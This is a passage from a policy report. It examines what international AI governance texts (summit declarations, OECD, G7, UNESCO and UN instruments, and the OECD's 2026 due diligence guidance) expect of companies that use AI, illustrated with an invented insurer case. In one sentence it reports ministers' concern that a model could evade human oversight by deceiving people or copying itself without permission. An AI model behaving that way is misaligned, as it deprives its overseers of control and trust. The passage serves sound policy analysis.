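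Still, the companies assess themselves, and the pledge says only that their results "can be consolidated". The pledge is also about the workplace, so it is more useful to the adjuster who uses a claims system than to the policyholder whose claim the system scores. An insurer could consult its unions and train its adjusters without ever comparing fraud referrals between districts.

Large corporate users also came together in Paris, but to promote faster adoption of AI in established industries. More than 60 European companies joined the EU AI Champions Initiative, including, according to Tech Monitor, the insurer Axa, the banks BNP Paribas and Deutsche Bank, and the manufacturers Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen. Euronews (2025) reported that the group, led by the venture capital firm General Catalyst, planned to work with the European Commission on a "drastically simplified AI regulatory framework".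 Simpler rules are not necessarily weaker, and a bank may want its AI to be both lightly regulated and safe, but governments made no requests of these companies in return.

### New Delhi: impact mostly means adoption

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the summits as moving from the existential risks of frontier AI at Bletchley to its real-world impact in New Delhi. The New Delhi declaration mostly uses "impact" to mean benefits, so this shift does not necessarily make corporate users more important, even though AI has much of its impact through them.

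The governments at the AI Impact Summit (2026) did not use the words "risk" or "harm" in their text. They wrote that wide-scale adoption of AI has "unprecedented potential" for economic and social development, and they took note of a Global AI Impact Commons, a voluntary platform for copying successful uses of AI across regions. This mild text has the broadest support of any so far. It was endorsed by 87 countries, including China and the two that had not signed in Paris, as well as the EU and a UN agricultural fund.

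On safety, the governments recognise the importance of security, "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and appropriate policy frameworks. "Industry" is broad enough to include banks and hospitals, and a bank's internal rules for its chatbot would count as a voluntary measure. But the governments don't ask any company to adopt such rules. They also recognise a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and best practices that "all can access and adapt to their contexts". If the tools turn out to be good, they might give a small hospital with no AI specialists more practical help than any of the earlier declarations. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh et al.) treats the move from existential risk to "secure and trusted AI" as a change in the whole discussion of safety.

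Developers made a separate set of promises in New Delhi, the Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the companies, and four Indian organisations: Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. Nolan reported that they agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, so that policymakers and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. One aim, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, is to analyse how AI is "being deployed across sectors", with "deployed" again used in the business sense. The other commitment, according to Global Government Forum, is to improve the testing of AI across languages, cultures and real-world uses.

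Developers made the commitment on usage data, but it is largely about corporate users. The data could show a government that insurers now send far more claims work to AI than they did a year ago. It is much less likely to show that roof claims from one district wait three weeks longer than the rest, because the developer sees what goes into its model and what comes out, but usually not what the insurer does next. If the insurer runs downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer may see nothing.

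Partnership on AI's *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* welcomes the use of such data and argues for standardised, real-time monitoring, so that governments, researchers and communities can check and improve outcomes across the AI value chain. This monitoring would probably require records from the insurers and hospitals that see the outcomes, but in their summit texts, governments have not asked them to keep any.

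| Summit | Text | Companies present or signing | What it asks of corporate users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Declaration (28 countries and the EU) | None signed; ten AI suppliers attended the testing session | An unspecified "role to play" |
| Seoul, 2024 | Leaders' Declaration (10 countries and the EU) | None signed | Nothing specific |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministerial Statement (27 countries and the EU) | None signed | Encouragement to find, prevent and remedy harm, and to consider energy use |
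| Seoul, 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 AI developers at first | Nothing; developers promise to report on appropriate uses |
| Seoul, 2024 | AI Business Pledge | 14 technology companies, later 15 | Nothing |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Hugging Face | Nothing specific |
| Paris, 2025 | Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work | Over 70 employers | From signatories: union consultation, training, supply-chain standards, self-assessment |
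| New Delhi, 2026 | Declaration (87 countries, the EU and a UN fund) | None signed | Nothing specific; governments promote adoption |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Frontier AI Impact Commitments | At least 11 AI developers | Nothing; developers publish data on how customers use AI |

### Was it right to concentrate on developers?

Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit set out some of the reasons governments focused on developers. They described severe risks that a model might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. These dangers depend heavily on what a model can do, which the developer shapes before any customer uses it. If the developer tests the model well once, every customer benefits, and thousands of insurers that use it to process claims don't each have to check whether it can help make nerve agents.

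There are also few frontier developers, so a government can quickly check which of the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments have published a safety framework. It could not do the same for every company with a chatbot. Because the signatories do similar work, their promises could also be fairly precise, whereas a sentence meant to cover banks, farms and dental clinics tends to be as vague as the one the ministers wrote about adverse impacts.

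This is a good defence of the commitments, but it does not justify saying so little about corporate users. Adding a paragraph for hospitals and employers would not have weakened the thresholds for biological weapons. Even the severe risks depend partly on use, as the ministers recognised when they suggested that assessments of frontier models consider "the broader system into which an AI model may be integrated". A model that drafts a bank's letters poses a greater risk if the bank also lets it move customers' money.

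The case for paying more attention to users starts with the harm that AI does now. When the newsletter Transformer published a draft of the Paris statement, its article *Leaked* criticized the draft for doing little even about "present-day" harms beyond setting up observatories. The final version is almost the same. Nick Moës of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and "group-based harms". The delayed claims from one district are a group-based harm, and a developer could keep every promise it made in Seoul without ever learning of them.

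Most of the criticism of the later summits, though, came from people who wanted governments to be tougher on developers. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, objected that the Paris draft lacked anything concrete on technical research or government testing. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called it "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". After New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that delegates had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control in the corridors, but that these "didn't make it to the official outcome". In the remarks quoted, none of these critics called for a text addressed to banks or hospitals. Corporate users have thus received little attention from either side, even though governments could act on both complaints.

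National politics can follow the same pattern. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for internal controls, internal and external checks on them, and board oversight at companies that train and deploy frontier models. President Donald Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but the six signatories all come from technology firms.

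### What Geneva could change

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. It has two priorities, according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office: fostering "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, and AI as a source of prosperity and progress. The first is promising for anyone who thinks the earlier summits neglected users, but so far it is only a theme. In *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss Federal Council includes business among the participants and hopes for partnerships and joint approaches that outlast the event, but it does not specify what companies should do.

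Contributors to a Swiss consultation in spring 2026 had more specific ideas. GenAI Zürich and ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) draws on an invitation-only roundtable and 52 substantive written submissions. Contributors were frustrated with summits that produce principles but no implementation. They asked for governance toolkits, templates for audits and transparency, and tools to help small and medium-sized companies adopt AI. The two organisations caution that this was not a representative survey, and the Swiss government has not promised to deliver anything they asked for. But La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July that AI governance must be operational and that Switzerland wants to connect rule-making more closely with concrete uses.

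Other preparations concern the supply of AI more than its use. Free Press Journal's *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties* reports that the two countries have explored closer cooperation on trustworthy infrastructure, data governance, sustainable data centres and access to computing power. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028.

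An audit template would help an insurer more than another affirmation of trustworthy AI. It could specify which groups of customers to compare, how often, and who must act when the results differ. Governments would not need to negotiate a new principle to justify it, because 27 countries, including Switzerland, already agreed in Seoul that organisations should seek to find and remedy the harm their AI causes.

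## Which other international texts speak to companies that use AI?

Governments have written more for companies that use AI outside the AI summits than at them, and much of it predates the summits. The OECD has had principles for organisations that operate AI since 2019, and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, has asked businesses for due diligence on AI since 2021. The G7, a group of seven large democracies, published its own principles two days before the Bletchley Park summit opened in November 2023. None of these texts is legally binding, but an insurer can learn much more from them than from the Bletchley Declaration's mention of "companies".

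### The OECD's principle of accountability

Much of the OECD's Recommendation on AI is advice to its adherents, which now number 47 by the OECD's count. But in one clause, the OECD's Council calls on "all AI actors" to put five principles into practice "according to their respective roles". The Recommendation defines AI actors as those who play an active role in the lifecycle of an AI system, including organisations that "deploy or operate AI".

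For corporate users, the important word is "operate", because the OECD uses "deploy" to mean releasing a system. The lifecycle phases it lists include, in order, planning and design, testing, making a system available, operating and monitoring it, and retiring it. An insurer that runs claims through a system every day, sets the cut-off scores and can withdraw the system is operating it on any natural reading.

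A shop whose vendor hosts and maintains its chatbot is harder to classify. The OECD mentions "AI system users" separately, among the people with whom AI actors should cooperate, so the shop could argue that it is only a user. That argument would be weak for a company that decides what the chatbot is for and which customers it serves, but stronger for the employee who types in the questions.

Under Principle 1.5, on accountability, AI actors should be accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other four principles. They should keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that someone can analyse an output or answer a question about it. They should also manage risks systematically and continuously in each phase of the lifecycle.

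The OECD's *Accountability (Principle 1.5)* describes accountability as an ethical or other expectation, found for instance in a code of conduct, that an organisation can explain its decisions and will act to get a better outcome after a bad one. It distinguishes this from liability, which concerns adverse legal consequences. An organisation can demonstrate accountability by documenting key decisions or, where justified, by allowing an audit.

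For the insurer, this means recording who set the cut-off for the fraud queue and why, and how often adjusters overrule the score. If a policyholder asks why a roof claim has waited three weeks, someone at the company should be able to find out. If the whole district is waiting, the insurer should do something about it.

The OECD makes all of this depend on an actor's role, the context and the state of the art, and makes risk management also depend on the actor's "ability to act". A company could use these words as an excuse, since the OECD has not said how large a role a retailer with a chatbot has. But "ability to act" also implies that corporate users should act where they can. The OECD doesn't expect the insurer to retrain the model, but the insurer can change the cut-off right away. On this reading, each task falls to whoever can do it, which is a reasonable answer to the mismatch between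 what developers control and what their customers know.

Governments strengthened the principle in May 2024, less than three weeks before the ministers in Seoul encouraged "all relevant actors" to find and remedy harm. The revision expanded the 2019 passages on traceability and risk management and moved them under accountability. It also added that AI actors should adopt "responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for the standards it recommends to companies generally. They should also cooperate where appropriate with suppliers, users and others along the value chain. The risks to address include harmful bias and threats to privacy, labour rights and intellectual property. The addition about cooperation is probably the most useful part of the revision for companies like the insurer, which can spot a skewed district but may need the vendor to explain it.

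The revised text also adds that AI actors should have safeguards, including human oversight, against uses outside a system's intended purpose. For example, a hospital might buy a tool to draft discharge letters, and its doctors might begin asking the tool about doses. The vendor may never learn of this, so the hospital is by far the best placed to provide the safeguards.

The OECD's principle on transparency also applies more naturally to companies that use AI than to those that develop it. Under it, AI actors should make people aware that they are dealing with AI, "including in the workplace", and give people harmed by an output enough information to challenge it. For example, a developer in another country can't tell an insurer's policyholder that software scored the claim, because it doesn't know who the policyholder is.

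The Recommendation has no procedure for checking whether any particular company does these things. An OECD committee must report on how the Recommendation is working within five years of the revision, so by 2029. (Complaints about companies go through the separate OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises.)

### The G7 principles, sorted by who can carry them out

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* also addresses organisations that use AI, although its title mentions only developers. In the introduction, the G7 offered guidance to organisations "developing and using" the most advanced systems, and wanted the principles to apply to all AI actors "when and as applicable". It issued the eleven principles in October 2023, after launching the Hiroshima AI Process that May under Japan's presidency.

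The G7 followed within weeks with a version for all AI actors, the *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors*. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (Habuka and Socol de la Osa, 2025) dates the ministers' endorsement of the whole package to 1 December 2023. In this version, governments recognise that different actors have different responsibilities. They want all actors to apply the eleven principles "when and as relevant and appropriate", but say that only developers can apply some elements, without specifying which.

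The principles can be sorted by asking who controls what each one is about. For a company that licenses a system and does not alter it, the result is roughly this:

| Hiroshima principle | Can a corporate user carry it out? | The corporate user's share | The developer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after deployment | Yes | Use the system as intended, monitor it, record incidents and act on them | Repair the model or software |
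| 5. Adopt and disclose policies on governance and risk | Yes | Policies for its own use of AI, including privacy | Policies for development and release |
| 10. Develop and adopt technical standards | Yes | Adopt standards, buy from suppliers that follow them, join in drafting | Build to the standards |
| 1. Identify, evaluate and reduce risks across the lifecycle | In part | Test on its own cases before use | Test the model and keep records of its development |
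| 4. Share information and report incidents | In part | Report incidents to suppliers and authorities | Share evaluations and findings on dangerous capabilities |
| 6. Invest in security | In part | Control staff access, protect its own data and servers | Protect model weights and algorithms |
| 7. Help people identify AI-generated content | In part | Add labels and disclaimers | Build watermarks and detection tools |
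| 8. Prioritise research on reducing risks | In part | Fund research or provide records for it | Research the safety of the models |
| 11. Protect data, privacy and intellectual property | In part | Control what staff put into the system | Manage training data and be open about it |
| 3. Report publicly on capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | No | Read the report and follow it | Publish a report with each significant release |
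| 9. Develop AI for the world's greatest challenges | No | None, though it may buy such systems | Choose what to develop |

Some of these placements are debatable. A large bank could pay for safety research under principle 8, while a dental clinic almost certainly won't. A retailer could publish a list of the places where it uses AI, but principle 3 concerns what a system can do, and the G7 asks developers to report this clearly enough for "deployers and users" to interpret the system's outputs. The placements also change if a company downloads or modifies the model. An insurer that downloads the weights has to secure them, and one that fine-tunes the model on old claims has to manage that training data.

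Still, a company that uses AI can carry out nine of the eleven principles at least in part. It is therefore exempt from much less under the G7's wording about relevance than the title of the October text might suggest.

A bigger problem is that the principles may not cover the AI a company uses. They cover "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others build on. Habuka and Socol de la Osa observe that the G7 avoided a rigid definition, probably to leave room for future technology. An insurer whose claims software uses a simple statistical model could reasonably conclude that the Hiroshima principles don't cover that software.

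### A twelfth principle, on use

The G7 added one principle that AI actors "should follow", with no qualifier about relevance. They should promote and contribute to the "trustworthy and responsible use" of advanced AI systems. This is closer to a principle written for corporate users than anything from the four summits, but the accompanying explanation gives little detail. AI actors should look for ways to improve their own and, where appropriate, other people's digital literacy, training and awareness of risks, such as the spread of disinformation. The G7 also encourages them to share information about emerging risks and vulnerabilities.

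An insurer could follow the twelfth principle by teaching its adjusters when to distrust a score and telling the vendor about odd results. Both are worth doing, since adjusters who have stopped checking the scores won't notice that claims from one district keep going to the fraud team. But the explanation doesn't cover deciding whether to use AI for a task at all or remedying any harm afterwards, which are surely also part of responsible use.

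The G7 gave developers much more guidance than it gave companies that use AI. Its Code of Conduct turns the eleven principles into detailed actions but, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa point out, leaves out the twelfth, which is the only one specifically about use. They also propose adding specific ways for people to obtain redress for harm from AI, which would matter to someone whose claim an insurer has wrongly delayed.

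They argue that codes of this kind can nevertheless have practical force. Companies may follow them in anticipation of regulation, private contracts can refer to them, and courts may consider them when deciding liability. Contracts are probably the easiest route for a company that uses AI. A hospital could require its supplier to provide the information described in principle 3 and to repair faults that the hospital reports under principle 2. A small clinic would find it harder to negotiate such terms with a very large software company.

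### The toolkit for smaller companies

The G7 eventually produced a toolkit to guide small and medium-sized companies that use AI. After the leaders' summit at Kananaskis in 2025, Canada held an online workshop on 24 July and followed it with a survey. According to ISED, the workshop and survey drew more than 260 participants from governments, companies of all sizes, non-profit organisations and universities in 26 countries. Canadian officials used the results, with contributions from the OECD and others, to write the toolkit.

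The toolkit covers companies with fewer than 250 employees, which make up 99% of businesses in OECD countries and employ two out of three workers. Most companies that use AI are therefore small, and nearly all companies that use AI could not follow principles that require a bank's compliance department.

Participants most often named principles 1, 2 and 10 as hard for small companies to apply. The toolkit restates each of them for a business user:

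- Principle 1, on risk across the lifecycle, becomes advice to think before using a system. The company should consider what could go wrong in the task, even one as ordinary as scheduling, and whether AI is appropriate for it. If the risk is higher, buying from a trusted supplier that has tested the system and provides a manual can help.
- Principle 2, on incidents and misuse, becomes advice to keep watching systems that carry elevated risk. A company with a customer service chatbot should monitor its answers, and if it is systematically wrong or customers can divert it to other purposes, the company may need the developer's help.
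- Principle 10, on technical standards, becomes mainly advice about buying. Products that conform to AI standards give some assurance about the supplier. The toolkit also encourages small companies to take part in setting standards.

Participants blamed their difficulty with principles 1, 2 and 10 on a lack of technical staff, trouble identifying and ranking risks, and poor coordination between parts of the business. These tasks do not belong only to developers, since a corporate user can carry out principles 2 and 10 on its own, and the toolkit's version of principle 1 requires no access to the model. The finding that these principles are difficult is only a rough guide, because ISED gives no figures for how many people named each one, and many participants did not work for small companies.

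ISED suggests starting with suppliers that a government has already vetted, such as those on a Canadian list for public procurement. This advice is realistic for a shop with twelve employees, which will not evaluate a language model itself. But a well-tested product can still fail in a particular business, so someone at the shop has to try it. A vendor may have tested its chatbot on thousands of conversations and still not know that this shop refuses returns on sale items.

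For companies that want more than a page of considerations, the toolkit recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and a Canadian standard for organisations with fewer than 500 employees. It also recommends the OECD's public database of AI incidents, where companies can look up what has gone wrong for others in their industry, and Japan's business guidelines, which include advice specifically for business users of AI. Most of these take some time to work through, and small companies lacked time, among other things.

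The G7 turned to other subjects in 2026, under France's presidency. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes commitments on children's safety and talks on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. This sharing could involve companies that use AI, since they often see a failure first.

### UNESCO and the United Nations

UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which member states adopted in November 2021, is the most demanding of these texts. Its AI actors include anyone involved in at least one stage of the life cycle, and use is one of the stages. "Business enterprises" and "end-users" are among its examples. An insurer that uses an AI system is therefore an AI actor, whether or not it also counts as operating the system. UNESCO also names insurers in a list of AI actors whom governments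 should involve in setting norms, though it may have meant companies that insure others against AI risks.

The Recommendation is voluntary, and UNESCO addresses it to states while also offering guidance to companies. In some passages, UNESCO says both should set up due diligence and oversight to find, prevent and reduce harm to human rights from AI, and to explain how they addressed it. Both should also monitor AI systems throughout the life cycle, including the data and the algorithms that make decisions. The insurer's quarterly comparison of fraud referrals by district would be a simple way to do this monitoring.

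UNESCO also covers the decision whether to use AI at all, which the G7's principles barely address. It says the AI method should be appropriate and proportionate to a legitimate aim, suit the context and rest on rigorous science. An insurer might find software proportionate for sorting ten thousand storm claims but not for accusing people of fraud. UNESCO also says a human should make the final decision when the outcome is hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

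UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence says people should know when AI has informed a decision about them and be able to ask for an explanation. If the decision affects their rights and freedoms, they should also be able to see the reasons and make their case to a designated staff member at the company who can "review and correct the decision". This is more specific than anything the OECD or G7 wrote on the subject. The insurer would have to assign someone to review decisions and correct them, and a customer service agent who can only tell customers their score would not be enough.

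UNESCO says that responsibility for decisions based "in any way" on an AI system should always rest ultimately with AI actors, in line with their role. Under this principle, an insurer that uses a vendor's AI system can't blame the software for a decision, and it can blame the vendor only for the vendor's part.

The UN General Assembly gave some of these ideas wider political support on 21 March 2024, when it adopted without a vote its first broad resolution on AI, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024). The resolution covers only civilian AI. Its account of the AI life cycle includes use, procurement and operation, the stages that corporate users control.

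In the strongest passage of its AI resolution, the UN General Assembly calls on states and, "where applicable, other stakeholders" to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with international human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. Elsewhere it counts the private sector among the stakeholders, so the call extends to companies where applicable. UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* omits "where applicable" and describes a call on all states and stakeholders, which is slightly stronger than what the Assembly adopted.

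A company with a biased system would first have to check whether it can fix the bias. If the insurer can correct the problem by moving a cut-off, it can probably keep using the system. If nobody can stop the system from penalising one ethnic group, the Assembly's wording suggests that the insurer should switch it off. The OECD wants AI actors to be able to override or retire a harmful system, but it doesn't say when they must do so.

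The Assembly also encourages notice, explanation, human review of automated decisions and effective redress for people those decisions harm. It more briefly advises the private sector as a whole to obey applicable law and act in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, every company should avoid harming people's rights and deal with any harm it is involved in, whatever technology it uses.

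The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in September 2024, adds less about companies that use AI. Its AI chapter, *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence*, calls for more investment, "particularly from the private sector and philanthropy", to help countries build their AI capacity. This passage treats companies as a source of money. But the Compact also led to a new forum where governments might discuss companies' conduct.

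### What the first UN Dialogue produced

The forum is the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is open to all UN members and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, delegations from 163 countries attended. That is nearly twice the number of countries that endorsed the New Delhi declaration. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* puts the total at more than 3,000 participants, including industry representatives.

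The outcome was a summary by the co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN lists four areas where they saw views converging: AI's promise and its wider implications, the divides between countries, human rights throughout the AI life cycle, and the need for cooperation because "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone". The last point resembles one in the Bletchley Declaration. It gives companies a role in governing AI but again does not describe a task for those that use it.

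The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) coordinated a statement from companies across industries in favour of wider AI adoption, which it presents in *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026). The statement lists governance among the foundations for adoption, alongside infrastructure and skills.

More practical work began the next day, when 180 people from civil society, universities, the UN and elsewhere met in the same city. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that they launched a project with the UN human rights office and the business network BSR to build human rights due diligence into the design of AI products. Companies that use AI would benefit from better products, but developers are mostly responsible for design. The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, about seven weeks before the Geneva summit.

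### How far the texts agree

The OECD, G7, UNESCO and General Assembly texts all cover the use of AI as well as its development. The OECD, G7 and UNESCO texts also tie responsibility to an actor's role, so a company is responsible for what it controls. A hospital that licenses a model, for example, is not expected to answer for how the developer trained it, but the licence does not relieve the hospital of its own responsibility for safety.

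The OECD, UNESCO and the General Assembly largely agree that the people affected should know that AI is involved, get an explanation and have some way to challenge the result. The G7's principles for developers include labels and disclaimers but no procedure for challenging a decision. All four bodies also connect AI to existing standards for business. The G7, UNESCO and the General Assembly refer to the UN Guiding Principles, and the OECD to responsible business conduct.

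This agreement is slightly less impressive than it looks because the texts are not independent. The G7 built its principles on the OECD's, and all seven G7 members belong to the OECD. The General Assembly took note of UNESCO's Recommendation before adopting its own resolution. That resolution still matters because the Assembly adopted it without a vote, which shows that no government objected strongly enough to insist on one.

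The texts differ mainly in which AI they cover. The G7's principles cover only the most advanced systems, while texts from UNESCO, the OECD and the UN General Assembly (for civilian AI only) also cover the ordinary software that decides who gets a loan or a job interview. The broader scope makes more sense for most corporate users, since the harm to a rejected applicant doesn't depend on how advanced the software was.

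The four bodies differ less in how much they leave open. None specifies how large a gap between districts should worry an insurer, how many claims it should check, or how soon it must pay the people it has kept waiting. An insurer would have to choose those numbers itself, whether it wanted to comply in good faith or do as little as possible.

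## What does the OECD's due diligence guidance expect of a company that uses AI?

The OECD released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026 at the New Delhi summit, where governments asked almost nothing of companies that use AI. The guidance puts these companies in their own category, Group 3, and gives them a process for finding and remedying the harm their AI does. An insurer that follows it still has to decide how large a gap between groups of customers is too large, but the OECD expects it to decide deliberately, explain the decision and check the results.

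### The standards behind the guidance

The OECD wrote the guidance to help companies apply its AI Principles and its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. The Guidelines cover labour, the environment, human rights, bribery, disclosure and consumers' interests. They date from 1976, and governments last amended them in 2023, according to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026).

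The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights were developed alongside the 2011 revision of the Guidelines, and the OECD considers the two aligned on due diligence. Under the Guiding Principles, a company should assess its actual and potential effects on human rights, act on what it finds, track its response and report on it. Both texts extend this due diligence to harm linked to the company through its business relationships. A hospital should therefore ask about the company that built its software as well as its own wards.

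The Guidelines also use "risk" to mean the likelihood of harm to people, the environment or society, whereas most companies use it to mean something that could hurt the company, such as a fine or a lost customer. A practice can harm people while benefiting the company. For example, an insurer that wrongly rejects valid claims saves money until someone complains, so its finance department might see no risk.

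Group 3 covers banks, manufacturers and shops because the Guidelines were never only for technology companies. A furniture maker that already checks its timber supply for harm would now also check the software that schedules its shifts. The OECD wants companies that use AI to treat it as part of this wider process. It wrote the guidance for multinational companies, but it deliberately leaves that term loose and expects small and medium-sized companies to carry out due diligence too. A clinic with one branch may fall outside the intended audience, though it could still use the method.

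All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back the guidance, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance* (Abelson and Bijelic, 2026). An expert group of more than 100 people from governments, companies, unions and civil society did the preparatory work, and the OECD took comments from its business, trade union and civil society advisers.

### Six steps for a company in Group 3

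The process has six steps, which companies should repeat and often carry out at the same time.

**Step 1** is to build responsible conduct into policies and management. The OECD suggests that the board take responsibility for AI and that a senior manager oversee the due diligence. The company should keep a record of its AI systems, train its staff, give them a way to raise concerns, and plan for failures and for retiring a system. It should tell suppliers what it expects and review its own buying habits, since a retailer that demands a chatbot within two weeks at the lowest price, for example, may leave the vendor no time to test it.

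**Step 2**, finding and assessing harm, contains much of what the OECD wrote specifically for users. A company in Group 3 should list all its uses of AI, for instance in hiring, marketing, customer service and procurement, and identify which suppliers built the systems. It then decides which uses need a closer look. The OECD lists uses that other frameworks treat as high-risk, including sorting job applications, managing workers, scoring credit and giving mental health advice. If a use carries little risk, the company may not need to investigate further.

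For riskier systems, the company should question the supplier. It should ask:

- which standards on responsible AI the supplier has committed to
- which significant harms or risks it has found
- how it decided which to address first
- what it has done or plans to do about them
- how it measures the results
- whether it provides or supports remedies.

If a supplier doesn't answer or sends only a brochure, the company can use academic studies, industry assessments, safety ratings or reports by campaign groups, but it should keep asking the supplier.

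**Step 3** is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. When a company uses AI to make decisions in its operations, the OECD says it may need to involve workers and unions. That can mean explaining the system's design and purpose, giving workers rights over data about them, and setting up a way to complain. If the AI is part of a product or service, the company could test it independently where technically feasible. It should also consider telling customers when AI produced or informed an output.

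**Step 4** is to track whether these measures work, and **Step 5** is to report on them publicly. **Step 6** is to remedy harm that the company caused or contributed to. The aim is to put people in the position they would have been in without the harm, which may require money, medical care, an apology or a change in procedures.

### Causing harm, contributing to it or being linked to it

How much a company should do depends on its connection to the harm. The OECD distinguishes three kinds of involvement, shown in this table. The example of causing harm is based on one of the OECD's, and the other examples are invented.

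| Involvement | When it applies | What the company should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities do the harm | Stop or prevent the harm and remedy what has happened | An employer dismisses workers whom it suspects, partly from its monitoring software, of organising a union |
| Contributing | The company adds substantially to harm together with others, or enables or encourages someone else to do it | Stop or prevent its own part, remedy that part and press the others to act | A shop pays a security firm for each suspected thief its face-matching system stops, and the firm sets the system to match too easily |
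| Directly linked | A business partner does harm that is connected with the company's operations, products or services | Press the partner to prevent and remedy the harm | A hospital uses a diagnostic tool whose developer bought images from a firm that mistreats its workers |

In the OECD's example, Company X develops a system that monitors workers through cameras, emails and the programs on their laptops. It can flag fatigue, aggression towards colleagues or frequent negative remarks about the company. Company A, which authorities have reportedly fined for union busting and for monitoring workers without their informed consent, buys the system for a distribution warehouse. Company A then uses the system's analysis of employees' sentiment in deciding to dismiss people it believes are organising a union.

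The OECD finds that the developer contributes to the harm because the system's intended use was likely to hurt people, its design lacked sufficient safeguards, and the developer sold it to a customer with a bad record. The OECD describes the developer as facilitating Company A "in causing the impact", so Company A, which uses the system, causes the harm. Company A should therefore stop doing so and provide a remedy, presumably by reinstating or compensating the workers.

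The OECD then considers a different customer, an academic institution that gets the same system for a study of productivity but also monitors its own employees without their informed consent. Here the developer does not contribute substantially to the harm, because the reported use was unlikely to do harm and nothing about the customer suggested a high risk. The OECD does not classify the institution's role, but by the same reasoning the institution causes the harm to its staff.

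A developer's responsibility therefore depends a lot on what it could foresee about its customers. A customer's own responsibility is the same whatever the developer could foresee, because the customer decided to monitor people and act on the results. If the developer was careless, it is responsible too, but that does not excuse the customer. The OECD says that companies should not shift their responsibility to others.

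A company's involvement in a harm can also change over time. In another of the OECD's examples, a company developing a tool to detect skin cancer buys images from a firm whose workers suffer psychological harm from labelling graphic pictures. The company is directly linked to that harm, and may come to contribute to it if it keeps buying the images and does nothing. The same could happen to a hospital that licenses the finished tool, though it is further from the workers and probably has less influence over their employer.

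### An insurer works through the steps

Suppose an insurer licenses a general-purpose model directly from its developer and instructs it to read home insurance claims and pay or reject them. The insurer receives 60,000 claims a year, 6,000 of them from customers who have asked for letters in a language other than the country's main one.

For Step 1, the board makes the claims director responsible for the system and decides that a gap of more than two percentage points between groups of customers will trigger a detailed review. The OECD recommends setting thresholds but gives no figures, so the insurer chose two points itself. With a threshold of ten points, it would have missed everything described below.

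For Step 2, the insurer lists 14 uses of AI and flags three: sorting claims, screening job applicants and drafting marketing emails. It tests the claims system first. Experienced adjusters decide a random sample of claims without seeing the model's decisions, until they have found 500 valid claims from second-language customers and 500 from everyone else. The model had rejected 45 of the claims from second-language customers (9%) and 15 of the others (3%), a gap of six percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the true gap is probably between three and nine points, so even the low end is above the threshold.

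The insurer then estimates that if second-language customers make 5,000 valid claims in a year and other customers make 45,000, the model will wrongly reject about 450 and 1,350 of them, respectively. At an average of €2,000 per claim, the insurer would keep about €3.6 million that it owed to 1,800 customers, including €900,000 owed to second-language customers.

To decide what to deal with first, the insurer compares severity and likelihood. The OECD divides severity into scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it reaches) and how far anyone can undo it. There is no formula for combining these, so the insurer has to use judgement:

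| Use of AI | Possible harm | Scale | Scope | Can the insurer undo it? | Likelihood | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting claims | Rejects valid claims, more often from second-language customers | High: €2,000 on average, and some families cannot repair their homes | About 1,800 customers a year | Mostly, by paying late | Certain: it is already happening | 1 |
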